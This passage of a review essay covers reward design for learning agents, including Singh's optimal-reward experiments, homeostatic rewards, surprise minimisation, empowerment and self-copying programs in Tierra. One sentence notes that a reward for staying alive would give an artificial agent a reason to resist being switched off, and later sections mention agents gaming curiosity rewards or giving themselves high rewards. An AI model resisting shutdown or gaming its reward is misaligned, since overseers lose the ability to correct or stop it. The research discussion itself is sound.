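The first two rows matter most because a meal relieves hunger for only one step, so the agent is nearly always hungry. They show that the best reward penalises thirst, even though fitness depends only on hunger. Many rewards led the agent to eat more over its lifetime than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of them penalised thirst.

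The penalty helps because it gives the agent feedback when it drinks. If the reward depends only on hunger, a hungry agent gets the same reward after drinking as before. It can learn that water is valuable only after it has eaten and the value of the food has spread back through its estimates to the water. With the penalty, a drink improves the agent's reward by 0.04 on the next step, so the agent can learn to find water before it has ever eaten.

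The best thirst penalty was 0.04 per step, and only a fairly narrow range around it did better than no penalty. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so at 0.04 it spares the agent roughly 0.4 in penalties, while a meal brings in about 0.5. Larger penalties kept agents better supplied with water but left them too little time to eat.

In the second experiment, the same grid had two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contained food, but the food was lost unless the agent ate it on the step just after opening the box. The 54,000 candidate rewards could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did during that half could affect its fitness.

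The best reward for that version gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening boxes was penalized slightly less than anything else a hungry agent could do. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and when the food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. An agent with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. It also tended to wait beside one box for it to close again, while the other agent got more food by running back and forth and eating from both.

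Singh and colleagues say that opening the empty boxes resembles play. In both experiments, the reward reflects what is the same in every life, such as the need for water or the fact that food comes in boxes, and the agent learns what changes between lives, such as which corner to go to.

Evolution might have achieved the same result by giving animals optimistic first guesses about the value of water and boxes. But experience corrects first guesses, while a reward for opening boxes does not wear off in this way. An agent born expecting boxes to be worth opening would find nothing in them and could lose interest before the food came.

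Real animals seem to find some activities rewarding that bring them no food or safety. Singh and colleagues cite findings from psychology that monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles and press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. They also report that hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Most psychologists concluded that the appeal of exploring is innate, rejecting an older theory that such activities become rewarding only because the animal has learned to associate them with food or relief from pain. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association. A learned reward also normally fades unless food or relief keeps following it, but the appeal of exploring does not.

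These findings fit the optimal reward problem well, but they aren't an independent test of it, since Singh and colleagues developed it partly to explain them. The experimenters also chose which features a reward could depend on, and they included thirst in one list and boxes in the other, so the search had to find only the right numbers. However, "fitness" in these worlds was food, which the agent noticed at once and could obtain thousands of times in a life. An animal gets far less feedback from real offspring, so the experiments may well understate how badly it would learn from fitness alone.

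### What an ideal agent would need

The difference is even larger in a third world, which has three dead-end corridors and one worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it, and plans as though its current observation told it everything about the world.

Singh and colleagues gave this agent a reward with two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions it had not taken recently in the same place. Over lives of 10,000 steps, the results were:

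| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the agent moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, but the next worm never appeared there, so it got stuck. In the best mixture of rewards, an action that the agent had not taken for a long time was worth nearly seven times as much as a worm.

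The reward for novelty compensates for a poor memory. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal would know where to look next. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) built such an agent in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* and found that it needed no reward for novelty. In long runs, the forgetful agent with the best mixture of rewards ate about 65 per cent as much as the agent that remembered.

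They also varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. In this version, the agent could see the worm from anywhere and needed up to 8 steps to reach and eat it. When rewarded only for eating, an agent that planned 3 steps ahead had no reason to prefer one direction over another if eating the worm would take more than 3 steps. Adding a reward for novelty made it search systematically, which in some cases helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. The novelty reward gave no advantage to agents that could plan 8 or more steps ahead. It also didn't help agents that couldn't plan ahead, because they moved at random whatever their reward was.

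Agents with different limits do better with different rewards. In one world, a dark room lies on the shortest route to the food, and the agent cannot tell the two squares inside it apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and coming out on the same side. The best reward penalised the agent for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong. With that penalty, the agent took the longer route around the room and ate more than six times as much. Sorg compares the penalty to anxiety.

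A limited lifespan can also change which reward is best. In an example from Sorg, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps long, the best reward made eating worms very pleasant and eating fish very unpleasant, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit from it. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward was the other way round. Agents whose reward followed the designer's own values did not benefit from fishing until lives were about 40,000 steps long. If the same holds for animals, two species living in the same place could need opposite tastes just because one lives longer.

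Sorg and colleagues conclude that a separate reward is useful because the agent is limited. In 2010 they also conjectured that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from one, and Sorg's thesis states this outright. An unlimited agent rewarded for the designer's objective already behaves as well as possible by that measure, so no other reward could improve its behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, go a little further. They argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better if it valued only having as many descendants as possible than if it also valued eating and sex. It would still eat whenever that led to more descendants, but would never eat or mate otherwise.

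An ideal animal could therefore have fitness as its only reward, but it would need more than fast thinking and a good memory. No amount of thinking would tell a newborn animal that some snakes are deadly. Evolution would have to supply it at birth with accurate expectations about the kinds of world it might live in. So even with fitness as its only reward, the animal would need to inherit, as beliefs, the knowledge that real animals inherit as fears and tastes.

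### Evolved and learned rewards

Researchers had let rewards evolve well before Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward problem. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, describe a 1991 study by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which each simulated agent had two neural networks. One network produced a reward, using connections that the agent inherited and could not change. The other network chose actions. The agent inherited this network's starting connections too, but adjusted them during its life by learning from the first network's output. Rewards could mutate between generations, so a lineage could evolve better ones. This setup is close to the optimal reward problem, with evolution shaping the source of the reward and learning shaping behaviour. However, Singh and colleagues note that the 1991 study had no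 general theory of what makes a reward good, and they interpret its evolved network as producing something more like a learned estimate of value than a basic reward.

Trying every candidate, as Singh and colleagues did, is practical only for very simple rewards. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds small computer programs. Each program calculated a reward for the world with food and water. The evolved rewards did better than the best of the 3,240 candidates, partly because they were not restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the programs' inputs slowed the search only a little.

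A decade later, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) used calculus instead of evolution to improve the reward. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's entire history. The agent starts each life behaving randomly and learns only from this reward. The designer's own reward measures how well the life went. The method estimates how a small change to the network would have affected the agent's learning, and therefore its lifetime score, then adjusts the network in the direction that would have raised the score. Over many lives, the network's rewards become better at helping new agents learn.

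In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. Although nobody had programmed it to, the learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back there. In a second test, the agent had to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the designer's reward never opened a box, while those with the learned reward did nearly as well as a strategy the researchers designed by hand. In a third, the values of two objects swapped every 250 attempts, and the learned reward began to discourage the agent's current habit shortly before each swap.

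These comparisons somewhat favour the learned reward, because it carried over knowledge from thousands of earlier lives and the simpler methods carried over none. A fairer comparison is with RL², which passes on learned behaviour instead of a reward. RL² did better than the learned reward on the original tasks, since its agents already knew how to get around at the start of a life. But when the experimenters reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down, the inherited behaviour failed badly. The learned reward still worked, because it depended on where the agent arrived, not on which command took it there. It also worked for agents with extra moves or a different learning method.

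Evolution may store some knowledge in rewards, rather than all of it in reflexes, because rewards can remain useful as an animal's body changes through growth or injury. The same liking for sugar can guide the learning of a newborn and of an adult with a broken leg. Reflexes have the advantage of working at once, without learning.

### One objective and several rewards

A single objective can therefore explain a whole system even when the learner inside it learns from a different signal. The selecting objective, which for animals is fitness, determines which reward functions persist. The felt reward is the signal an individual animal learns from, whether or not the animal is conscious. Silver and colleagues accept this distinction in their account of an animal's internal reward. Satinder Singh co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the papers on optimal rewards.

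Selection for reproductive success has produced intelligent animals by giving them other things to want. But evolution provides no example of an individual that became intelligent by learning from its own reproductive success, and the result of the agent that ate one worm in 10,000 steps suggests that such an individual might learn very little.

Whether evolution selects for a single quantity is therefore a separate question from whether a brain has a single reward. The experiments combined hunger, thirst and novelty into one number because the agents' learning methods require one. Evolution could equally have produced several signals and a rule for combining them, and it would still have selected them by their effect on fitness. So the fact that fitness is one quantity is not evidence that a brain has only one reward. For the same reason, the dopamine neurons that don't fit a single prediction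 error are not evidence against the idea that evolution selects for fitness.

The claim that the choice of reward matters little is a harder problem for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. In the worm world, changing the agent's reward multiplied the amount of food it got by more than 370. With food and water, a small change in the penalty for thirst could remove the advantage of a special reward. Silver and colleagues could reply that these agents were weak and that their hypothesis is about good ones. The planning experiment partly supports this reply, because a special reward no longer helped once the agent could plan far enough ahead. But 8 steps were enough only because the world had nine squares. In the natural world, where starting a family takes years, every agent is limited, so the details of its reward are likely to matter.

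Anyone copying evolution's method must search for a good reward as well as train an agent on it, and testing each candidate takes whole lifetimes. If each of the 54,000 rewards in the box experiment went through 200 lives of 20,000 steps, the search took about 216 billion steps, not counting the different learning settings the experimenters also tried. The methods of Niekum and of Zheng and colleagues search more efficiently, but they too need many complete lives and someone to supply the objective that scores them.

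## Survival as a reward: bodily needs, surprise and open options

A designer could try to avoid that search by choosing an objective that every living thing shares. The simplest candidate is survival, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent is alive. The designer doesn't have to list foods or dangers, and the reward applies in any world where an agent can die. It also gives an artificial agent a reason to resist being switched off, even if its designer didn't want that.

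### A reward for each step alive

Suppose an agent faces the same risk of death, $p$, at every step. It receives 1 now, and with probability $1-p$ it reaches another step with the same prospects. Its value therefore satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-p)V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 in 100 risk of death per step, the value is about 50. Cutting the risk to 1 in 1,000 raises the agent's expected life tenfold, from 100 steps to 1,000, but raises the value only to about 91. This is because a discount factor of 0.99 acts like an additional 1 in 100 risk at each step, so removing most of the actual risk removes less than half of the combined risk. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the two values are about 91 and 500, and with no discounting they equal the expected length of life.

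A designer can raise $\gamma$, but learning from a constant reward is still hard. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has come to value every state at 100, which is the value of living forever. Its prediction error on an ordinary step is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 - 100 = 0$, whether it is eating or walking towards a cliff. The error changes only at death, because no further reward follows. The agent's estimate for its last state is then far too high, but a dead animal cannot use the correction.

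A simulated agent can restart after dying, and over many deaths it learns to expect a bad outcome first at the edge of a cliff and then on the path leading to it. Even so, each death provides only one piece of information about a whole life. A reward for offspring comes too rarely to teach an animal much. The animal could instead be rewarded at every step for being alive, but that reward never varies.

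### Keeping the body in balance

Hunger gives an animal feedback long before starvation kills it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out a reward based on the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable has a set point, its ideal level, which evolution has to supply. If $h_i$ is the current level of variable $i$ and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the animal's drive is

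$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

and its reward for a step is the fall in drive, $r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$. The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal has an energy deficit of 3 and a temperature deficit of 4. Its drive is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. If it eats enough to remove the energy deficit, its drive falls to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal is already warm, the same meal reduces its drive from 3 to 0, so the reward is 3. The cold reduces the reward from food, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

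The cold, hungry animal can also warm itself first, which earns 2, and then eat, which earns 3. Eating first earns 1, and warming up afterwards earns 4. Both orders earn 5 in total, because without discounting the rewards always add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. This is a problem, since an animal could let itself come close to death and lose nothing by it, provided it recovered later. Discounting solves the problem. Collecting the terms for each $D$ in the return gives

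$$\sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so an animal that maximises its return also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 5 to 0 in one step and stays there, while another's rises from 5 to 9, stays at 9 for a step and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both earn 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first still earns 5, but the second earns only $-4 + 0 + 0.81 \times 9 = 3.29$. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is a reason for animals to discount rewards.

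Because the animal learns from all the reward that follows an action, it can also act before its body needs anything. In an older experiment, laboratory animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. A cue came before each injection. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up early kept them closer to the set point overall.

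The body also takes time to absorb what an animal swallows. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and computes the reward from that estimate. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that it doesn't provide. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus for very tasty food. A simulated animal then keeps eating past its set point until the harm of another mouthful cancels the bonus.

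### Where the body's signals fall short of survival

A homeostatic reward can differ from a reward for survival. Once an animal has reached all its set points, its drive cannot fall any further, so its return from then on is at best zero. If a hawk kills it instantly and its rewards stop, its return is also zero. An agent with only this reward would have no reason to avoid hawks. The designer has to count injury or death as a large deviation from the set points, or add something like fear.

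The drive also has no threshold at which the animal dies. The earlier bird needs 5 more seeds to survive the night and can choose between a certain 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7. Keramati and Gutkin favour values with $n > m > 1$, which make a meal worth more to a hungrier animal. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of the deviation from the set point. If 5 seeds would bring the bird exactly to its set point, the certain option leaves a drive of 1, while the gamble leaves a drive of 16 or 4, an average of 10. The bird therefore takes the certain 4 seeds. Keramati and Gutkin present this caution as protection against rare, severe deviations, which it often is, but here it leads to certain death when the gamble offers an even chance of survival. Most experiments have not found the switch to gambling that survival would require, so the homeostatic reward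 may still describe real birds better than the energy budget rule does.

An agent also has to avoid states that would kill it before it could learn about them. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 untrained agents that started 30 units from the set point and could move one unit at a time. Over 1,500 steps, none went further than 61 units from the set point, because being punished for moving outwards made an agent less likely to do it again. This works if the fatal limit is far away and the body changes gradually. At least one agent would have died if the limit had been 50 units, and an animal that steps off a cliff gets no smaller punishments first to learn from.

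Yoshida and colleagues built learning agents that had to keep their internal state stable by acting on their surroundings. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), they found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This makes sense, because an agent would get the same reward for eating when it was already full. In other work, Yoshida made survival itself the objective, with agents that maximise their probability of surviving over many steps.

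Survival probability can give feedback at every step if the agent can tell from its body how much danger it is in. The chance of surviving several steps is the product of the chances for each one, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\ln\big[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots\big] = \sum_t \ln(1-p_t)$$

Each step's reward is then $\ln(1-p_t)$. An agent that cuts its risk of death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 by eating gains about 0.009 per step straight away. But the agent needs some way to know how dangerous each bodily state is. Hunger and cold are rough signals of that danger.

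### One learner or several

The homeostatic reward combines all of an animal's needs into one number. An alternative is to give each need its own learner and combine the learners' outputs to choose each action. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*.

The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. An agent could see the resources in the nine squares around it and the levels of its four internal supplies. All four supplies began at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and ran down slowly, so an agent that stayed in one corner would run short of the other three. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps.

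One type of agent used a single neural network, which learned from the drop in the combined drive. The other used four smaller networks with about as many parameters in total. Each received a reward for only one need and estimated how good each move was for that need. The agent added up the four estimates and usually chose the move with the highest total.

The single learner needed a long early period of random moves to do well. The agent with four learners did at least as well with almost no random moves, and it reached its set points sooner. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need also provides exploration for the others. When thirst takes the agent to the water, the hunger network gets experience of a part of the world that hunger alone would not have led the agent to visit.

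Halfway through the agents' lives, the experimenters fixed the fourth supply at 20, a level neither type of agent had met before. The agent with four learners kept its other supplies steady, but the single learner's other supplies were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The results favour separate learners, but the comparison changes the reward as well as the number of learners. The combined drive used $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. If it included the fixed supply, with its deviation of 15, closing a deficit of 3 in another supply would earn the single learner only $\sqrt{15^4 + 3^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.18$. The network responsible for that supply would still earn 9. Some of the single learner's trouble may therefore have come from a reward that barely changed with its other needs. A single learner that received the sum of the four separate rewards would be a better comparison.

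Hamidi and Deacon cite this experiment and a 2023 sequel as evidence for keeping objectives separate. The experiment is evidence that separate learning can be faster, but the agent with four learners still adds up four numbers before every move. It learns about each need separately, then combines them to choose what to do.

### Minimising surprise

Some researchers have looked for a more general principle behind homeostasis. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in his free-energy theory that organisms act to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation or a bodily state, $-\ln p(o)$. A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and a state with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9.

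A brain usually cannot calculate this probability exactly, since it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can instead minimise a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the brain's current guess about the hidden causes $s$, and the second term measures how far that guess is from the best one. An organism can lower $F$ by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that its observations are less surprising. For example, a person who feels unexpectedly cold can work out that a window is open and then close it.

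Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory by assuming that evolution has confined a species to a narrow range of bodily states, so that the probability of finding a member in state $H$ is proportional to $e^{-D(H)}$, where $D(H)$ is the drive. The surprise of a state is then its drive plus a constant, so reducing surprise and satisfying bodily needs are the same thing. The cold, hungry animal with a drive of 5 is in a state about 148 times less probable than its set point, since $e^5 \approx 148$. When it eats and its drive falls to 4, the ratio drops to about 55.

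The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. An agent that wants to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, silent room, where it would predict everything correctly, but animals don't do this. Defenders reply that surprise depends on the kind of creature. A mouse in an empty room gets hungrier every hour, and starving is a very improbable state for a living mouse. Staying there therefore becomes more surprising over time, even though the room doesn't change.

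The reply works, but only if experience can't change some of the mouse's expectations. If the mouse learned all its expectations from what usually happened to it, it would come to expect hunger during a long famine, and starving would no longer surprise it. The expectation of being well fed therefore has to stay fixed, which makes it very much like a set point.

Silver and colleagues object that one cannot direct surprise minimisation at arbitrary goals. A possible answer is that a designer can write any reward as an expectation. If an agent expects each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{r(o)}$, where $r(o)$ is the reward for that outcome, then its surprise is $-r(o)$ plus a constant. An agent built to expect many pebbles would reduce its surprise by collecting them. This meets the objection, but the designer still has to choose the reward when setting the expectations. Surprise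 minimisation may be a useful theory of how brains perceive and act, but as an account of what an agent should want, it is either too narrow or equivalent to choosing a reward.

### Empowerment

Another proposal is to reward an agent for having control over its future, whatever it later uses that control for. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, traces the principle, called empowerment, to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the empowerment of a state $s$ as

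$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)} \big[ H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A, s) \big]$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the next state and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the agent could end up in many different states. The second is high when the outcome remains uncertain even after the agent has chosen its action. Empowerment is the difference, at its largest over all the ways the agent could choose.

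In the middle of an open grid, four moves lead reliably to four different squares, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three possible outcomes and empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If every move sends the agent to a random square, its choice makes no difference and empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 for a dead agent, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to stay alive even without a reward for survival.

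How much control an agent measures itself as having depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and sees nothing until the end, when it learns whether its two choices were different. Neither choice has a predictable effect on its own, so the agent finds no control if it measures one step at a time, but 1 bit if it measures both steps together.

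The main failure is that an agent can have high empowerment while doing nothing useful. A dial with 16 settings gives an agent 4 bits of control, twice as much as the middle of the grid, so the agent may spend its life turning the dial. Two agents can also earn a high reward by sending each other arbitrary messages and replying in a predictable way. Belikov compares this behaviour to compulsive video gaming and doubts that any change to the agent can prevent it. He points out that even people addicted to games eventually have to stop to get food and other resources.

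He therefore proposes changing the world instead, so that every action uses energy and an agent short of energy loses control of its movements. Suppose a weak agent's move has a 50% chance of being replaced by one of the four moves, chosen at random. Its empowerment in the middle of the grid then falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. Food would restore its control, so an agent that valued only control would learn to look for food. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a similarly vulnerable agent, which finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse.

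Belikov proposes this as an experiment in a world of predators and prey, and does not claim to have shown that it works. An obvious weakness is that an agent that found a dial next to a food supply could stay there forever. He hopes other agents would disrupt this by competing for resources, but thinks they might instead divide the resources and leave one another alone. As with Silver and colleagues' robots, the agents would have to develop much of their intelligence in response to difficulties in their world.

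### Variety of future paths

Ramirez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose rewarding variety itself. An agent with this objective tries to keep many different sequences of actions and states open and to use all of them. One way to measure the variety at each step is to add the uncertainty about the agent's next action to the uncertainty about what that action will lead to:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \big[ H(A\mid s_t) + H(S'\mid s_t, A) \big]$$

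An agent that maximises this sum acts as randomly as it safely can. Suppose it has four possible moves almost everywhere and each move has a predictable effect. Choosing at random gives 2 bits per step, which adds up to 200 bits when discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$. At the edge of a cliff, one of the four moves is fatal. If the agent still chooses equally among all four, it can expect $2 + 0.99 \times 0.75 \times 200 = 150.5$ bits. If it chooses equally among the three safe moves, it gets $1.58 + 0.99 \times 200 = 199.6$ bits. The agent is therefore careful at the edge, because surviving lets it keep acting randomly later.

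In this example, every safe step earns the same 2 bits, so the objective rewards each step alive and also favors acting unpredictably. As with the simpler survival reward, an agent that does not already know about cliffs gets no warning from its reward as it approaches one. Bodies help here too, if hunger or injury gradually reduces what an agent can do.

Randomness in the world causes a separate failure because this measure adds the uncertainty that remains after an action, whereas empowerment subtracts it. A screen that shows one of 1,000 equally likely patterns at each step would give the agent almost 10 extra bits per step just for watching. The designer can remove the term for this uncertainty, but then the measure counts only variety in the agent's own choices.

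Silver and colleagues' objection about arbitrary goals also applies to empowerment and path variety. Keeping options open is useful for almost any later goal, but pursuing that goal eventually means giving some of them up. A person who saves money for the options it provides, but never spends any, has the same problem.

### Rewards that wear off

Empowerment and path variety are intrinsic motivations, a family of rewards that an agent computes from its own experience. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that hunger is internal but extrinsic, because a hungry agent looks for food for the sake of a particular outcome. Baldassarre points out that hunger goes away after a meal and comes back when energy runs low, while curiosity about a particular object usually goes away for good once the agent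 has learned about it.

One way to program curiosity is to reward an agent for the size of its prediction errors, but then pure noise will always be rewarding, because the agent can never learn to predict it. Rewarding learning progress, the fall in error from one attempt to the next, avoids this problem. An agent's errors stay equally large however long it watches random static, so it gets no reward for watching and moves on.

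Other versions fail in less obvious ways. Belikov considers a reward for the information an observation provides about the hidden state of the world. An agent could earn this reward forever by throwing a fair die, because each throw provides about 2.6 bits. Diversity Is All You Need rewards an agent for learning skills that are easy to tell apart by where they lead. An agent that starts in the middle of a circle can earn this reward by taking a short step in a different direction for each skill, without exploring the rest of the circle. Belikov suggests combining rewards so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. A reward for novelty, for example, would push this agent outwards. But he accepts that an agent could exhaust or exploit any fixed combination, and that open-ended learning also needs a world that keeps producing new challenges.

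### Choosing new goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, doubts that searching for one ultimate objective is worthwhile. He accepts that natural selection produced all biological intelligence, but says this is little practical help in working out how intelligent behaviour arises. He thinks the ability to invent new objectives may be an important part of human intelligence. For example, Bruce Masters set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs, a goal that no other objective seems to have required.

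Gershman's agent first chooses a goal, such as reaching a particular place, and then learns to achieve it, receiving a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise. Gershman calls the agent's rule for choosing goals a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state. If the agent just chose the goal with the highest value, it would choose the nearest easy one again and again.

His main example of a subjective function is expected prediction error. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of value, adding up the discounted prediction errors $\delta_t$ gives

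$$\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t = \big[R_0 + \gamma \hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[R_1 + \gamma \hat V(s_2) - \hat V(s_1)\big] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma \hat V(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later estimate. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain. On average, the discounted rewards add up to the true value $V(s_0)$, so the expected prediction error is

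$$U(s_0) = V(s_0) - \hat V(s_0)$$

This requires the estimates to stay within some limit and to change slowly, if at all, while the agent adds up the errors. The agent is attracted to goals that will turn out better than it currently estimates. In the table's example, the true value is what the agent would get if it learned to pursue the goal well.

| Goal | True value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
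|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the nearest tree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Climb the tree | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cross the river | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Jump over the tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking to the tree has the highest value, but the agent has already mastered it and has nothing to gain by this measure. Jumping over the tree is impossible, and the agent's estimate already reflects that. The agent therefore chooses to climb. As it learns, its estimate for climbing rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the expected error falls to 0. Crossing the river then has the largest expected error, so the agent switches to that.

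The rule also limits what an agent can gain from some kinds of cheating. An agent that can choose its own rewards might give everything a high reward, but it would soon come to expect this and its prediction errors would disappear. Gershman compares this to the way people get used to good fortune. The sign of the error matters too. Some earlier methods reward both positive and negative errors, so their agents may seek out unpleasant surprises as well as pleasant ones.

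Gershman cites experiments with children as support. When experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but more of them jumped for the high pencils when invited to play a game. Children also walked straight to a box of stickers when told to fetch some, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. Jumping has a less predictable result than reaching, so it gives a child more to learn from. These findings fit expected prediction error, but they would fit learning progress about equally well.

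Some of the other evidence depends on assumptions about what the animals or people expected. Pigeons preferred a key that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, provided a coloured light told them in advance whether food was coming. Gershman supposes that the pigeons underestimated the value of the uncertain key, so the expected error was positive. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests, and he supposes that they overestimate their prospects, so the expected error is negative. He has independent evidence that people tend to be optimistic. But unless the estimates are measured separately in each case, the theory could explain either seeking information or avoiding it.

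It is also unclear how an agent would calculate its expected error. The agent does not know the true value of a goal, and if it did, it would correct its estimate and the error would vanish. It would have to predict which goals will surprise it, perhaps from how quickly it has improved at similar ones. Gershman says he has not yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm, and that experiments still have to show whether it works with a very large number of possible goals.

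An animal that has mastered finding berries still needs to eat them every day, but expected prediction error alone would give it no reason to. Gershman lets the agent maximise a mixture, $\alpha V + (1-\alpha)U$, of a goal's value $V$ and its expected prediction error $U$, so mastered goals keep part of their value. With $\alpha = 0.2$, walking to a familiar tree is worth 0.18 and learning to climb it is worth 0.44. A starving agent would practise climbing first even if the familiar tree had the only berries, unless hunger made the berries more valuable. An agent with a body therefore seems to need something like a homeostatic reward as well as a rule for choosing new goals.

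Gershman's proposal is consistent with the reward hypothesis. His agent follows one rule throughout its life, but its goals under that rule keep changing. He acknowledges that any two-level problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary one, with a single reward, by adding the agent's internal state to the state of the world. The reward would then depend on the agent's own estimates. But he doubts that looking for one fixed goal helps anyone understand or build intelligence.

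## Artificial agents rewarded for surviving and reproducing

For more than thirty years, researchers have tested a single fixed goal in simulated worlds where programs reproduce or die out. In one of the earliest worlds, the programs received no reward. Those that made more copies of themselves became more common, as microbes do.

### Programs that copy themselves

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory fills with self-copying programs. Ray compares memory to living space and processor time to energy. He wrote the ancestor, an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The memory usually held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 programs of that size. Occasional errors produced mutants.

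Ray left out any formula for fitness because he thought that if an experimenter decides in advance what counts as fit, evolution can only find what the experimenter had in mind. He wanted open-ended evolution, in which programs develop structures and processes that their creator did not design or foresee.

A Tierra program jumps to another piece of code by giving a pattern, and the computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest match, which may lie in a neighbour's memory. A program cannot overwrite its neighbour, but it can run the neighbour's instructions. Parasites evolved that had lost their own copying code and used a host's instead, and a typical one had only 45 instructions. Ray also reports hosts that were immune to parasites, hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites, and social programs. According to the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*, the social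 programs passed control of the processor among themselves until a later type took control and never passed it on.

This ecology is rich for such a small world, but programs could succeed in it without becoming more complicated. The smallest one that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions, about a quarter as many as the ancestor. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so losing instructions can be an improvement when success depends only on copying.

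### Avida and the hardest function

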